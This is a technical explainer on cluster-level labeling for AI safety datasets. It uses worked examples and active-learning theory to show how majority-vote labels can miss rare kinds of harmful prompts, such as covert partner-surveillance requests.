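# Cluster-Level Labeling and the Rare Harmful Cases It Mislabels in Safety Datasets

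## What cluster-level labeling is and why it is used

Cluster-level labeling is a method for labeling a large dataset with few human judgments. An algorithm sorts the examples into clusters of similar items, people (or a language model in their place) judge a few items from each cluster, and every item in a cluster then gets the same label. The method is useful for building safety datasets, which are collections of prompts, chat messages or transcripts marked harmful or harmless that developers use to train and test content filters. A safety dataset may hold hundreds of thousands of examples when the people available can read only a few thousand. An important weakness for safety work is that if harmless examples outnumber a type of harm in every cluster, every example of that harm gets labeled harmless.

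### The shortage of judgments

Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about 2 million chat messages from four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children, to find out which unsafe messages got past its filter. They grouped the messages into 38,856 conversations and labeled 2,000 of those by hand, roughly one in twenty. They used a language model to label the full collection, and it flagged 7,254 conversations as unsafe. They acknowledge that this method may miss subtle or rare kinds of unsafe chat. The model classified each conversation individually, so this was not cluster-level labeling, but they used it because there were too many conversations to label by hand, which is also the usual reason for labeling clusters.

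Safety data also costs more to label than most data. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), which describes a content-filtering model, lists annotation cost among the field's standing problems because the work takes specialized judgment and often trained reviewers. In *ClusterClean*, Dimitriadou, Manghwani and Hoad describe a team of ten people at Amazon who labeled about 50,000 messages from buyers to sellers as abusive or not, and who still disagreed over cases such as out-of-office replies. They estimate that each message takes about 30 seconds, so the 150,000 messages on which they later tested their own method would take 1,250 hours to label by hand.

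Many of the prompts that reviewers would have to read are nearly identical. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on content filters for specialized fields, reports that removing near-copies reduced 72,544 prompts from two publicly available safety datasets to 28,161. Applying one judgment to a group of similar prompts avoids paying a trained reviewer to read nearly the same prompt two or three times.

### The procedure on twenty prompts

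Suppose a chatbot has received twenty prompts. Fifteen are about phones, such as how to back up messages, how to share a location with a sister, or why the battery drains. Two of the fifteen ask how to secretly read a partner's messages. The other five are about threats. Four are requests for the chatbot to write a threatening message, and the fifth is from someone who received one and wants to know what to do. Six of the twenty prompts are harmful, but nobody has identified them yet.

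First, a language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, so that prompts with similar content lie close together. Next comes the clustering, most often with an algorithm called k-means. The user picks a number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm starts from *k* random centers. It assigns every example to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its examples, and repeats both steps until the centers stop moving. In symbols, it looks for the clusters *C*₁ to *C*ₖ, with centers *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ, that make the total squared distance

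Σᵢ Σ_{j ∈ Cᵢ} ‖Eⱼ − μᵢ‖²

as small as it can, where *E*ⱼ is the embedding of example *j*. Harm appears nowhere in that expression. With *k* = 2, the twenty prompts would plausibly fall into a phone cluster of fifteen and a threat cluster of five.

A person now judges three prompts from each cluster. These six judgments are seed labels. The majority judgment in each cluster becomes the label for the whole cluster, and the remaining fourteen prompts receive propagated labels, which are based on the cluster they are in. The threat cluster is labeled harmful whichever three prompts the person reads. The phone cluster is almost certainly labeled harmless, and would be even if the person read all fifteen prompts, because 13 would be judged harmless and 2 harmful.

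*ALPHA* (Luo, Jha and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to log lines from a large computer system, using 15 clusters to tell normal events from anomalies. In one version, a language model judged the five lines nearest each cluster's center, and the majority judgment became the cluster's label. In another, each cluster got one human label. This second version needed 15 human labels instead of 5,000, and a classifier trained on the result scored as well as one trained on all 5,000 (95.7 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall). However, six in ten of the lines in the training set were anomalies, so we can infer little from this experiment about harms that occur once in a thousand examples.

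### Variants

Versions of the method differ in how many seeds they use and where the seeds come from. Using one seed per cluster requires the least labeling, but one odd example can then mislabel a whole cluster. Taking a vote among several seeds protects against that. Luo and colleagues take seeds from the center of the cluster, as does *DISCOVER* (2025), which applies the idea to sensor data from smart homes. Central examples are chosen because they are typical, so an unusual example near the edge cannot become a seed. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) uses random members of the cluster as seeds. Random seeds give some idea of how mixed the cluster is, and the method uses this to split mixed clusters into smaller ones before taking the majority label.

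Methods differ in how they label a cluster when its seeds are missing or disagree. Dimitriadou and colleagues cluster a few hundred messages that people have already labeled together with the unlabeled ones, then give each cluster the most common label among its labeled messages. If a cluster has none, a person labels one random member and the whole cluster takes that label. *Semi-Supervised Classification of Social Media Posts* (Simonson, 2021), a thesis on finding posts connected with the sex industry, is more cautious and spreads labels in only some clusters. Just over 12,000 of more than 50,000 posts got a label this way, with an estimated accuracy of 98.6 percent. The others stayed unlabeled, which leaves most of the labeling work still to be done.

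Researchers can also cluster the seeds instead of the whole dataset. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents. Two experts labeled 44,376 posts on a five-level toxicity scale. For each level, the researchers used k-means to find 20 centers among the posts at that level, then gave every other post or comment the level of its nearest center. This produced labels for 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments, about 56 for each post the experts had read. Each center has a single level, so there is no majority vote that could replace a rare level with a common one. But if the experts' posts included no examples of some kind of malicious post, that kind has no center of its own, and its examples take the level of whichever center is nearest.

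Two other variants don't use clusters. In nearest-neighbor labeling, each unlabeled example takes the majority label of the few seeds closest to it. Graph-based propagation also links unlabeled examples to each other. Jochum, Alt-Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Label Propagation for Re-Annotation of Document Layout Analysis Datasets*, connect each item to its 20 nearest neighbors, weight the links by similarity, and pass labels along the links repeatedly until the scores stabilize. A label can then reach an example that isn't similar to any seed, as long as a chain of similar examples connects it to one.

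Dimitriadou and colleagues compared both of these with their own method on the 150,000 Amazon messages. All three were right more than 92 percent of the time when they marked a message abusive, but the cluster method found over 60 percent more of the abuse than either of the others. The researchers think this is because new kinds of abuse had appeared since people labeled the seeds. These formed clusters with no seeds in them, which the cluster method asked a person to label. The other two methods had no such step. On average, a person answered fewer than four of these questions per run. The comparison therefore mostly shows the value of a few extra human judgments on clusters without seeds, and doesn't establish that clusters work better than neighbors.

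Hash matching is the strictest variant. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from an item's content, and some kinds of hash give similar fingerprints to similar items. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of attacks on AI coding assistants, uses one called MinHash to find pairs of prompts with a word overlap of at least 0.90. Overlap is the number of different words the two prompts share divided by the number of different words in both combined. The study used these matches to delete copies, but a labeling project can use them to give a copy the label of its original.

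### The assumption behind all of them

All of these variants assume that examples that lie close together probably share a label, which Jochum and colleagues call the smoothness assumption. It holds up well for log lines. When Luo and colleagues plotted their clusters beside the true labels, the two plots nearly matched, which makes sense because the same fault keeps producing the same line of text.

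Prompts and chat are harder, because an embedding mostly reflects subject and wording, while harm often depends on who is doing what to whom. Even a strict hash can miss this difference. For example, two prompts might each contain thirty distinct words and differ only in that one says "my phone" and the other says "her phone". They share 29 of 31 words, an overlap of 0.94, so they pass the 0.90 threshold and count as copies. Dasgupta and Hsu warned that clusters "may not be aligned with labels at all". They also found that plain word counts gave poor clusters on newsgroup posts and that other representations of the same posts gave better ones. Whether two examples count as similar therefore depends partly on the labeler's choices, such as the embedding and the number of clusters. The standard aids for choosing that number, which Luo and colleagues use, measure only how compact and well separated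 the clusters are. They don't use labels, so they cannot show whether a compact cluster mixes harmful and harmless examples.

### Choosing what to judge and labeling what nobody judged

People use clusters to decide which examples someone should read and to label examples that no one has read. Discussions of the method often conflate these two uses.

Grouping for the first job is common and mostly harmless. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling transcripts across different lengths or scores, since nobody can read every transcript in a large dataset. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used a similar approach to test an automated scanner that looks for rule violations. Because violations were rare, the researchers aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark instead of a random sample,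 and they still struggled to reach 100 confirmed violations. But a person read each transcript before giving a verdict on it. Bad sampling can waste a reviewer's time or leave a rare type undiscovered, but it doesn't give any transcript a false label.

Sampling by cluster can be a good way to find rare cases. Dasgupta and Hsu tested a method that does this on 43,500 records from seven classes, the smallest of which made up 0.014 percent of the data, or about six records. Random sampling needed more than 8,000 judgments to find at least one record from every class. Their method needed 880, because it stopped requesting judgments on clusters that already looked uniform. But when the judging stops, the same algorithm assigns every record the majority label of its cluster, so a rare record that was found and correctly labeled can lose that label if records of another class outnumber it in the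 cluster.

Clusters can also be used only to describe data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, uses a language model to classify each conversation separately and k-means only to summarize the resulting patterns. The summary might omit a rare conversation, but this doesn't change that conversation's label. The errors at issue here arise only when clusters are used to assign labels.

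### Measuring the result

The twenty prompts are enough to illustrate the basic measures. Labeling marks the fifteen phone prompts as harmless and the five threat prompts as harmful.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | Share of examples that carry the majority label of their own cluster | (13 + 4) of 20, or 85% |
| Prevalence | Share of harmful examples in a dataset or cluster | 6 of 20, or 30%; in the phone cluster 2 of 15, or 13% |
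| Precision | Share of examples labeled harmful that truly are | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Harmful recall | Share of truly harmful examples labeled harmful | 4 of 6, or 67% |
| Minority failure mode | A type of harmful example that makes up less than half of every cluster in which it appears | Requests to read a partner's messages in secret: 2 of 15 in their only cluster |

People tend to quote purity, which can make clustering look better than it is. The textbook page *Evaluation of clustering* points out that purity reaches 100 percent if every document gets its own cluster, though the method then saves no work. Dimitriadou and colleagues add that purity is misleading on imbalanced data. Putting all twenty prompts in a single cluster would still give a purity of 70 percent, because 14 of them are harmless. If one example in a thousand were harmful, a single cluster holding everything would have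 a purity of 99.9 percent and a harmful recall of zero.

Prevalence also matters when reading published results. In the Amazon test, 71.7 percent of the messages were abusive, and the method labeled 94.6 percent of those correctly at a purity of 90 percent. In most safety datasets, harmful examples are the minority, so a vote tends to go against them.

Harmful recall can also hide failures because it averages over types of harm. In the example, it is 67 percent overall, but 100 percent for threats and zero for secret surveillance. A minority failure mode differs from ordinary labeling noise because, when harmless examples fill the rest of its clusters, labels that are correct for the majority miss every case of it. Whether a type of harm is a minority failure mode depends on the clustering. With a different embedding or more clusters, the two surveillance prompts might form their own cluster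 and get the right label.

"Minority" here refers to cases that are outnumbered within their cluster, not to social groups, though the two can coincide. If only a few users of a platform write in some dialect, threats in that dialect may land in clusters made up mostly of its ordinary conversation, and the labels will then miss the cases of the people who receive those threats.

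## What theory promises when clusters are nearly pure

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008) proved the main result on how many human judgments cluster-level labeling needs to keep the share of wrong labels small. If a dataset can be divided into a modest number of nearly pure clusters, their algorithm will probably label almost every example correctly, and the number of judgments it needs depends on the number of clusters rather than the number of examples. But the guarantee limits only the total share of wrong labels. If a type of harm makes up a smaller share of the dataset than that limit, every example of it can be mislabeled without breaking the guarantee.

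### How the algorithm works

A dataset may have no obvious clusters, or it may divide equally well into ten groups or twenty, as Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, a survey of the field, points out. To avoid fixing the number of clusters in advance, Dasgupta and Hsu start from a tree. At the bottom, every example is a cluster of its own. A standard clustering program merges similar clusters step by step until a single cluster, the root, holds the whole dataset. Any set of clusters from the tree that covers the dataset without overlapping is a partition. The algorithm begins with the root as its only cluster and then works as follows:

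1. It picks a cluster from the current partition. In the simplest version, larger clusters have a proportionally larger chance.
2. It draws a random example from that cluster, and a person judges it. The label counts toward every smaller cluster in the tree that contains the example.
3. After a batch of judgments, it calculates a range for each cluster in which the true share of each label probably lies.
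4. It replaces a mixed cluster with smaller ones from the tree if their estimated error is lower.
5. When the budget runs out, every example takes the majority label of its current cluster.

The range in step 3 extends roughly 1/*n* + √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) to either side of the observed share *p*, where *n* is the number of labels from the cluster. If all five labeled prompts are harmless, the true harmless share is probably between 80 and 100 percent. If all 100 are harmless, it is probably between 99 and 100 percent, so a harm that makes up one prompt in 200 could still be present in the cluster.

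Step 4 has a safeguard against splitting on too little evidence. A label becomes usable for a cluster only when its highest plausible error is less than *β* times the lowest plausible error of any other label. Dasgupta and Hsu set *β* to 2 in their experiments, so with two possible labels, the lower end of the label's range has to be above one third. Until some label passes this test, the algorithm estimates the cluster's error as 100%. So if a reviewer finds one request to read a partner's messages among thousands of phone prompts, that one label isn't enough to create a harmful cluster. The reviewer would have to find more such requests in the same small branch of the tree.

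Random drawing matters because a method that chooses which points to label can miss a whole group. Dasgupta and Hsu give an example in which the data lie along a line, with 45 percent in a group at each end and two groups of 5 percent between them. A common strategy is to fit a boundary to a few labels and then keep labeling the points nearest to it. The boundary can settle near one of the small groups, so the strategy never samples the other and confidently mislabels all of it. More labels don't help, because they all come from points near the same boundary. In the tree algorithm, a random draw from a cluster is also a random draw from whichever smaller cluster it falls in, so the estimates stay valid as clusters split. This works only if the tree doesn't depend on the labels.

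### The error of a partition and the main theorem

The theorem measures success by the share of examples that would get a wrong label if every cluster took its true majority label. For a partition *P*, this is

ε(*P*) = Σ_{v ∈ P} *w*ᵥ (1 − maxₗ *p*ᵥ,ₗ)

where *v* runs over the clusters in *P*, *w*ᵥ is the share of the dataset in cluster *v*, and *p*ᵥ,ₗ is the share of cluster *v* whose true label is *l*. The term in brackets is therefore the share of the cluster outside its majority. In the earlier example of twenty prompts, the phone cluster holds 75 percent of the data and is 2/15 impure, and the threat cluster holds 25 percent and is 1/5 impure. The sum is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, the complement of the 85 percent purity. A missed surveillance request adds exactly as much to it as a harmless prompt marked harmful.

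Theorem 1 compares the algorithm with any good partition that exists somewhere in the tree. Call that partition *Q*, and choose an error allowance *η* that is at least as large as ε(*Q*). Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the share of wrong labels is at most

(*β* + 1) ε(*Q*) + *η*

once the number of judgments reaches the order of

(*β* + 1)/(*β* − 1) · |*Q*|/*η* · log( 2^{d} *k* *B* |*Q*| / (*η* *δ*) ).

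Here |*Q*| is the number of clusters in *Q*, *d* is the depth of the deepest one in the tree, *k* is the number of possible labels, and *B* is the number of judgments in a batch. Nobody has to know *Q* beforehand. If the tree contains a nearly pure partition, the algorithm will do almost as well as that partition, and the number of judgments it needs grows with the number of clusters divided by the allowed error. The logarithm adds little apart from the effect of depth, which is in an exponent inside the logarithm and so multiplies the number of judgments directly.

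Suppose a tree contains a partition into 100 clusters with an average impurity of 1 percent. With *β* = 2 and *η* = 0.01, the theorem limits wrong labels to 4 percent of the dataset. This limit holds after a number of judgments on the order of 100/0.01 = 10,000, multiplied by a constant, the tree's depth and the logarithm. The large savings come from the fact that the formula doesn't include the number of examples. The same number of judgments could label a hundred thousand examples or a hundred million, though a larger dataset may need a deeper tree.

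A cluster's majority label becomes usable only after the cluster has received enough random draws, and small clusters receive few. In the proof, the allowance *η* covers the total weight of the clusters that are still too small. So even a perfectly pure cluster of harmful examples can end up with the wrong label if it is small, because the random draws may hardly ever reach it.

### When the choice of questions helps

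Theorem 1 covers the simple version that picks clusters by size. The adaptive version picks each cluster with probability proportional to its size times an upper estimate of its error, so it soon stops picking large clusters that look pure.

Dasgupta and Hsu calculate the benefit for an idealized tree with two labels. Every cluster is either pure or split one third to two thirds, and every impure cluster divides into two equal halves, one pure and one impure. After *d* splits, one impure cluster remains with a weight of 2⁻ᵈ, and it contains all the error. A constant number of judgments from that cluster is enough to halve the error. Random sampling reaches the cluster about once in 2ᵈ draws, so its error falls as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of judgments. With adaptive sampling, the error falls as 1/*n*², apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of one in ten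 thousand takes around 10,000 judgments with random sampling and around 900 with the adaptive rule. The adaptive rule still samples some items from clusters that look pure. Ignoring those clusters would reduce the error faster in this example, but Dasgupta and Hsu call it imprudent in general because an ignored cluster may turn out to be impure.

In this tree, the minority label makes up a third of every impure cluster, starting with the root, so a few questions at each level show where to look next. But if a harm makes up only one in a thousand examples in a large cluster, the first few hundred examples labeled from that cluster will usually all be harmless, and the adaptive rule will turn to other clusters.

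### Guarantees without a good tree

Theorem 1 is useful only if the tree contains a good partition. In *PLAL*, Urner, Wulff and Ben-David (2013) replaced this requirement with a condition on the data. Urner (2013) gives the details in a doctoral thesis, *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, and also points out that the depth of the tree in Dasgupta and Hsu's bound is hard to control.

PLAL treats examples as points in a cube and divides the cube into cells by halving one coordinate at a time. At level *k*, a person judges (2*k* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*))/ε examples in each open cell, where ε is now the share of wrong labels the user will accept. With ε = 1 percent and *δ* = 5 percent, that is about 300 judgments for the whole cube and almost 1,700 for a cell at level 10, counting the labels carried over from larger cells. If all the judgments in a cell agree, PLAL gives that label to every remaining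 example in it. Otherwise, PLAL splits the cell in half. This is stricter than a majority vote, because a single harmful label prevents PLAL from labeling the whole cell harmless.

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, PLAL gives wrong labels to at most a share ε of the sample, and this holds for any arrangement of the data. The condition on the data, Probabilistic Lipschitzness, determines only how many judgments are needed. For each distance *λ*, a function *φ*(*λ*) caps the share of examples that have an example with the opposite label within that distance:

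Pr_x [ Pr_y ( |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| > ‖*x* − *y*‖/*λ* ) > 0 ] ≤ *φ*(*λ*)

where *f* gives each example its label, 0 or 1. An ordinary Lipschitz condition would demand an empty gap between harmful and harmless examples. The probabilistic version lets them come close together, as long as the share of such cases shrinks as the distance does. The expected number of judgments is then at most *q*ₖ2ᵏ + *φ*(*λ*ₖ)*m* for any level *k*, where *q*ₖ is the number of judgments per cell, *λ*ₖ is the widest spread of examples within a cell, and *m* is the size of the sample. The first term pays for checking up to 2ᵏ cells, and the second for the examples left in mixed cells.

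How much labor this saves depends heavily on the number of coordinates. When *φ*(*λ*) is proportional to *λ*, as it is for a flat boundary running through evenly spread data, the bound grows as *m*^{d/(d+1)} (1/ε)^{1/(d+1)}, where *d* is now the number of coordinates. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million examples and an error of 1 percent is about 46,000 judgments in two dimensions and about 980,000 with an embedding of 500 numbers, so in the second case it guarantees almost no reduction in labor. Urner notes that real data often vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, and expects trees adapted to those directions to do better.

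The thesis assumes that each example has one fixed label, and its worked bounds use cells chosen without regard to the data. *Hierarchical label queries with data-dependent partitions* (Kpotufe, Urner and Ben-David, 2015) gave a new description of the data that allows for a low level of label noise and for clusters built from the data. This brought the theory closer to the clustering programs people use.

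None of these results lets a labeling project check purity in advance. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, analyzed the case where every example takes the label of the nearest judged example. The impurity of the resulting groups then equals the labeling error, which nobody can calculate without the labels. Equilbey also examined bounds that use distances instead of impurity, including one that depends on the largest distance from any example to its nearest judged one. Even in its improved form, this bound is informative only when that distance is smaller than the gap between the two closest examples with different labels. On 2,000 images of handwritten digits, a standard method for spreading out the judgments had to label between 88 and 93 percent of the images to meet that condition, depending on how Equilbey measured distance. The condition would probably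 be even harder to meet on safety data, where nearly identical prompts can need opposite labels.

### What the bounds allow for a rare harm

Suppose the prevalence *π* of harmful examples is at most *η*, and the whole dataset is treated as a single cluster. The cluster's majority label is harmless, so its error is *π*, and it meets the condition of Theorem 1 with |*Q*| = 1. The theorem then bounds the error by (*β* + 1)*π* + *η*. Labeling every example harmless gives an error of only *π*, which is well within the bound, even though harmful recall is zero.

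To exclude this outcome, the allowed error must be below the prevalence. If harm occurs once in a thousand examples, *η* has to be below 0.001 even when the clusters are perfectly pure, so |*Q*|/*η* is more than 1,000 judgments per cluster. That only ensures that some harmful example gets the right label. To guarantee a harmful recall of 90 percent, the total error must be no more than a tenth of the prevalence, or 0.0001. With 100 pure clusters, |*Q*|/*η* is then a million judgments, before the constants and logarithms. For a dataset of a few hundred thousand examples, judging every example individually would take fewer judgments. In general, the number of judgments needed for the guarantee grows in proportion to one over the prevalence.

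These are worst-case figures, and the algorithm can do much better when harmful examples are grouped in a branch that it samples early. But the theorem does not guarantee that this will happen.

PLAL requires unanimous labels before it labels a cell, but it can still miss rare harmful examples. If one example in a thousand is harmful, the first 300 judged will all be harmless about 74 percent of the time. PLAL then labels the entire dataset harmless and stops. The resulting error is 0.1 percent, within the permitted 1 percent. Finding at least one harmful example with 95 percent probability takes about 3,000 random judgments. Reviewers' mistakes also make unanimity hard to reach. If reviewers mark 1 percent of harmless prompts as harmful, a batch of 300 harmless prompts will contain at least one false alarm about 95 percent of the time, so PLAL will keep splitting cells that contain no harmful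 prompts.

Urner's thesis discusses a related condition, local conservativeness, which limits the share of examples whose labels differ from those of nearly all their neighbors. A harmful prompt surrounded by similar but harmless prompts is one such example. A dataset can easily contain such prompts and still satisfy the condition, because they are a tiny share of the whole.

A recent guarantee for labels produced by AI models has the same limitation. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) starts with a model's predicted label and an uncertainty score for every example. Experts label a random sample, which gives an upper estimate of the errors among the model's most confident predictions. The method accepts these predictions as long as the estimate stays within a chosen limit, and experts label the rest. The total error then stays below the limit with high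 probability, whatever the quality of the model.

Candès and colleagues consider an extreme case where the model is always wrong but confident on one group and always right but uncertain on another. They worry that experts will waste time on the second group, and they propose correcting the uncertainty scores cluster by cluster. They set aside as trivial the case where the error limit is so large that experts wouldn't waste this time, but that case is the usual one for a rare harm. If a model confidently labels every covert surveillance request harmless, and these requests are 0.1 percent of the data, a 1 percent error limit allows accepting all of those labels.

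### The neglected cluster

Dasgupta and Hsu describe a case in which their adaptive rule does worse than random sampling. Two clusters, A and B, each hold half of the data. A is 5 percent impure and B is 50 percent impure. The rule allocates questions in proportion to estimated error, so B gets ten for every one A gets. But splitting B does not help, because every smaller cluster inside it is also half one label and half the other. Splitting A further could reduce its error to zero. Random sampling would divide its questions equally between the two clusters and find the useful split sooner.

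They reply that this can happen only when even the best partition is quite impure, and that the harm to the result is limited. Either the adaptive rule samples the improvable part of the data at least half as often as random sampling would, or the current error is at most twice that of the best partition, plus sampling error. In the example, the current error is 27.5 percent (2.5 points from A and 25 from B), and a perfect split of A would lower it only to 25 percent, which supports their reply.

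This is a sound defense of total accuracy. But suppose that, in a safety dataset, B consists of insults that reviewers judge harmful half the time, with no pattern that clustering can detect, and A consists of phone prompts, one in twenty of which asks how to spy on a partner. The spying requests then account for the entire 2.5-point gap between the current partition and the best one. Judged by total accuracy, a partition that catches all the spying requests is barely better than one that catches none. The insults also make the unrelated spying requests harder to find, because ten of every eleven questions go to the insults.

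*Active learning using region-based sampling* (Dasgupta and Freund, 2023) addresses part of this problem. It describes the 2008 method as poorly suited to very noisy data. Its own algorithm uses overlapping regions of different sizes to distinguish a cluster where every example is equally likely to be positive or negative from one that combines a clearly positive part and a clearly negative part. The algorithm directs extra questions to examples that lie in both a positive and a negative region, which the paper calls "known unknowns". This would stop most of the questions from going to B.

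It would not necessarily lead anyone to the spying requests in A, because an example becomes a known unknown only after the algorithm has identified a region around it where harm clearly predominates. Because the correct label can change within an arbitrarily small neighborhood, no amount of sampling makes a label certain, so Dasgupta and Freund pair each targeted question with one drawn at random from the whole dataset. Finding a harm that hasn't yet shown up in any region depends on these random questions. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, it takes about 1,000 of them, on average, to find the first case.

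### Guarantees for each group

Some theorists have replaced the total error with a separate limit for each group. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, use the example of a program that detects lung cancer in medical images. If an aggressive type of cancer is uncommon, the program can achieve high overall accuracy while making most of its mistakes on the patients who most need treatment. They prove that a classifier *f*, trained on labeled examples, can satisfy

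*L*(*f* | *g*) ≤ min_{h ∈ H} *L*(*h* | *g*) + O( √( log(|*H*||*G*|) / #(*g*) ) )

for every group *g* in a list *G* at once. *L*(*f* | *g*) is the classifier's error within the group, *H* is a set of candidate classifiers to compare it with, and #(*g*) is the number of labeled examples from the group. A large harmless majority cannot dilute this error, because each group has its own.

The limit on a group's extra error depends on #(*g*), the number of labeled examples from that group. Halving the extra error takes four times as many. For a harm that occurs once in a thousand examples, collecting 100 labeled examples takes about 100,000 judgments if the examples are drawn at random. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) avoids this by drawing the same number of examples from every group in each round. A labeling project can do that only if it can already identify members of the group,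 which it can't for a harm that no one has noticed. Tosh and Hsu allow for very large families of groups, which may include types nobody has named, but the limit for each group remains loose until people have labeled enough examples from it.

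## How a majority label erases rare harmful examples

Majority labels can miss a rare harm even when reviewers judge every prompt correctly. The number of harmful examples they miss depends only on each cluster's size and the share of its members that are harmful.

### Accuracy and recall from the same clusters

Let cluster *i* hold a share *w*ᵢ of the dataset, and let *p*ᵢ be the share of its members that are harmful. If every cluster gets its true majority label, accuracy is the same as purity:

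accuracy = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ max(*p*ᵢ, 1 − *p*ᵢ)

This is one minus the error ε(*P*) in the theorem that Dasgupta and Hsu proved. Harmful recall uses the same quantities but counts only harmful examples:

recall = Σ_{i: pᵢ > ½} *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Every cluster contributes at least half its weight to the accuracy formula, but a cluster that is 49 percent harmful adds nothing to the numerator of the recall formula, the same as one that is 1 percent harmful.

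Suppose a dataset has 100,000 prompts in 100 clusters of 1,000. Two clusters consist mainly of requests for threatening messages and are 90 percent harmful. The other 98 are about everyday subjects, and 1 percent of each is harmful. The harmful prompts in these 98 clusters all come from people who want to spy on a partner. For example, the phone cluster has ten requests to read a partner's messages, and the travel cluster has ten requests to find out which hotel a partner is staying in.

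The dataset then has 2,780 harmful prompts, with 1,800 in the two threat clusters and 980 in the everyday clusters. Majority labels are right for the 1,800 harmful prompts in the threat clusters and the 97,020 harmless prompts in the everyday clusters, so accuracy and purity are both 98.8 percent. Harmful recall is 64.7 percent (1,800 out of 2,780), and recall on the 980 spying requests is zero. Labeling every prompt harmless would give an accuracy of 97.2 percent.

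As with the theorem, high accuracy guarantees some recall on harmful examples only if wrong labels are rarer than harmful examples. Here 1.18 percent of the labels are wrong and 2.78 percent of the examples are harmful, so recall is at least 57.6 percent.

The next table varies the share of spying requests in the 98 everyday clusters and leaves the threat clusters as they are.

| Share of spying requests in each everyday cluster | Spying requests in total | Accuracy | Harmful recall | Recall on spying requests |
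|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98 | 99.7% | 94.8% | 0 |
| 1% | 980 | 98.8% | 64.7% | 0 |
| 5% | 4,900 | 94.9% | 26.9% | 0 |
| 10% | 9,800 | 90.0% | 15.5% | 0 |

At 5 percent, spying requests outnumber harmful prompts in the threat clusters by almost three to one, but the labels still miss every spying request. Majority labels can miss a harm that is rare within each cluster even when it is the most common harm in the dataset.

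### What a sample of seeds reveals

These figures assume that the project knows each cluster's true majority. In practice, it estimates the majority from seeds, and ten random seeds per cluster are enough. The majority label among those ten matches the true majority more than 99.8 percent of the time in a threat cluster and practically always in an everyday cluster. The project therefore needs 1,000 judgments to label 100,000 prompts, and using more seeds would change almost none of the labels.

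The seeds are also the reviewers' only chance to notice the spying requests. The probability that ten random seeds from an everyday cluster contain none of its ten harmful prompts is

C(990, 10) / C(1000, 10) ≈ 0.904

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. So a reviewer who works on a single cluster will probably see nothing wrong. Across all 98 everyday clusters, the 980 seeds will contain about ten spying requests, but these will mostly be in different clusters, where nine harmless seeds outvote each of them. If the project stores only the winning label for each cluster, it loses the evidence that its reviewers collected.

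Reviewers would need to judge 258 seeds in a cluster of 1,000 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of its ten spying requests. Dasgupta and Hsu note that the most accurate way to make such estimates is to use the binomial or hypergeometric distribution directly. The hypergeometric distribution fits here because reviewers don't judge the same prompt twice. With *n* seeds, the chance of missing all ten harmful prompts is C(990, *n*)/C(1000, *n*), which first drops below 5 percent at that number. For 100 clusters, reviewers would make 25,800 judgments instead of 1,000. They would read more than a quarter of the dataset and would still find no harmful prompts in about five of the 98 everyday clusters. If a cluster had only one harmful prompt, a 95 percent chance of seeing it would take 950 seeds.

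Even then, finding one harmful prompt doesn't get the other nine labeled harmful, because most of the cluster is still harmless. The 258 seeds would contain 2.6 of the ten spying requests on average. If the project keeps the individual judgments on its seeds, about 253 of the 980 requests get the right label and the other 727 stay mislabeled. Harmful recall then rises from 64.7 to about 74 percent.

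Some methods can even overwrite the labels people give to individual examples. *A Rapidly Deployable Classification System using Visual Data* (2018), a study of methods for labeling images of weeds, tested one such method, a form of label propagation. In several runs on one dataset, the method mislabeled every image of sowthistle, the rarest plant, even though it started with several sowthistle images that people had labeled.

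### Seeds from the center of a cluster

Projects that take their seeds from the center of each cluster can do worse than this. Ten random seeds give each prompt in a cluster of 1,000 a 1 percent chance of selection, but if the seeds are the ten most central prompts, the other 990 have no chance. If the spying requests are all in the outer half of the phone cluster, 258 random seeds have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, while 500 central seeds include none. The usual formulas for sampling error assume random draws, so reviewers can't use them to treat those 500 harmless prompts as strong evidence that the cluster is pure.

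Rare harmful prompts may tend to lie near the edge of the cluster. The center is the average of 1,000 embeddings, 990 of them from harmless prompts, so typical harmless prompts determine where it lies. A request that adds something unusual to an ordinary question about phones will tend to lie farther out. But a spying request that closely follows the wording of a common harmless question could lie at the center, and choosing central seeds would then find it sooner than choosing random ones. Experiments would have to show which pattern is more common.

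Central seeds can also produce the wrong majority label. Suppose the 100 harmless prompts in one of the threat clusters lie nearest its center, with several kinds of threat around them. All ten central seeds are then harmless, so the cluster's 900 harmful prompts are labeled harmless. Harmful recall for the dataset drops from 64.7 to 32.4 percent, while accuracy falls only from 98.8 to 98.0 percent.

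### Whether finer clusters solve the problem

One remedy is to use more clusters, which works if the harmful type forms its own group. Brodinova, Zaharieva and colleagues (2017), in *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data*, show this with points on a plane that form one large group and two small ones. With three clusters, k-means put part of the large group with the small ones. With six, it gave each small group its own cluster and split the large group among the other four. Similarly, if the ten spying requests in each everyday cluster lie close together and apart from the rest, splitting the dataset into 10,000 clusters of about ten prompts could isolate them. One seed per cluster would then be enough to label every spying request correctly. This takes 10,000 judgments, a tenfold reduction instead of a hundredfold one.

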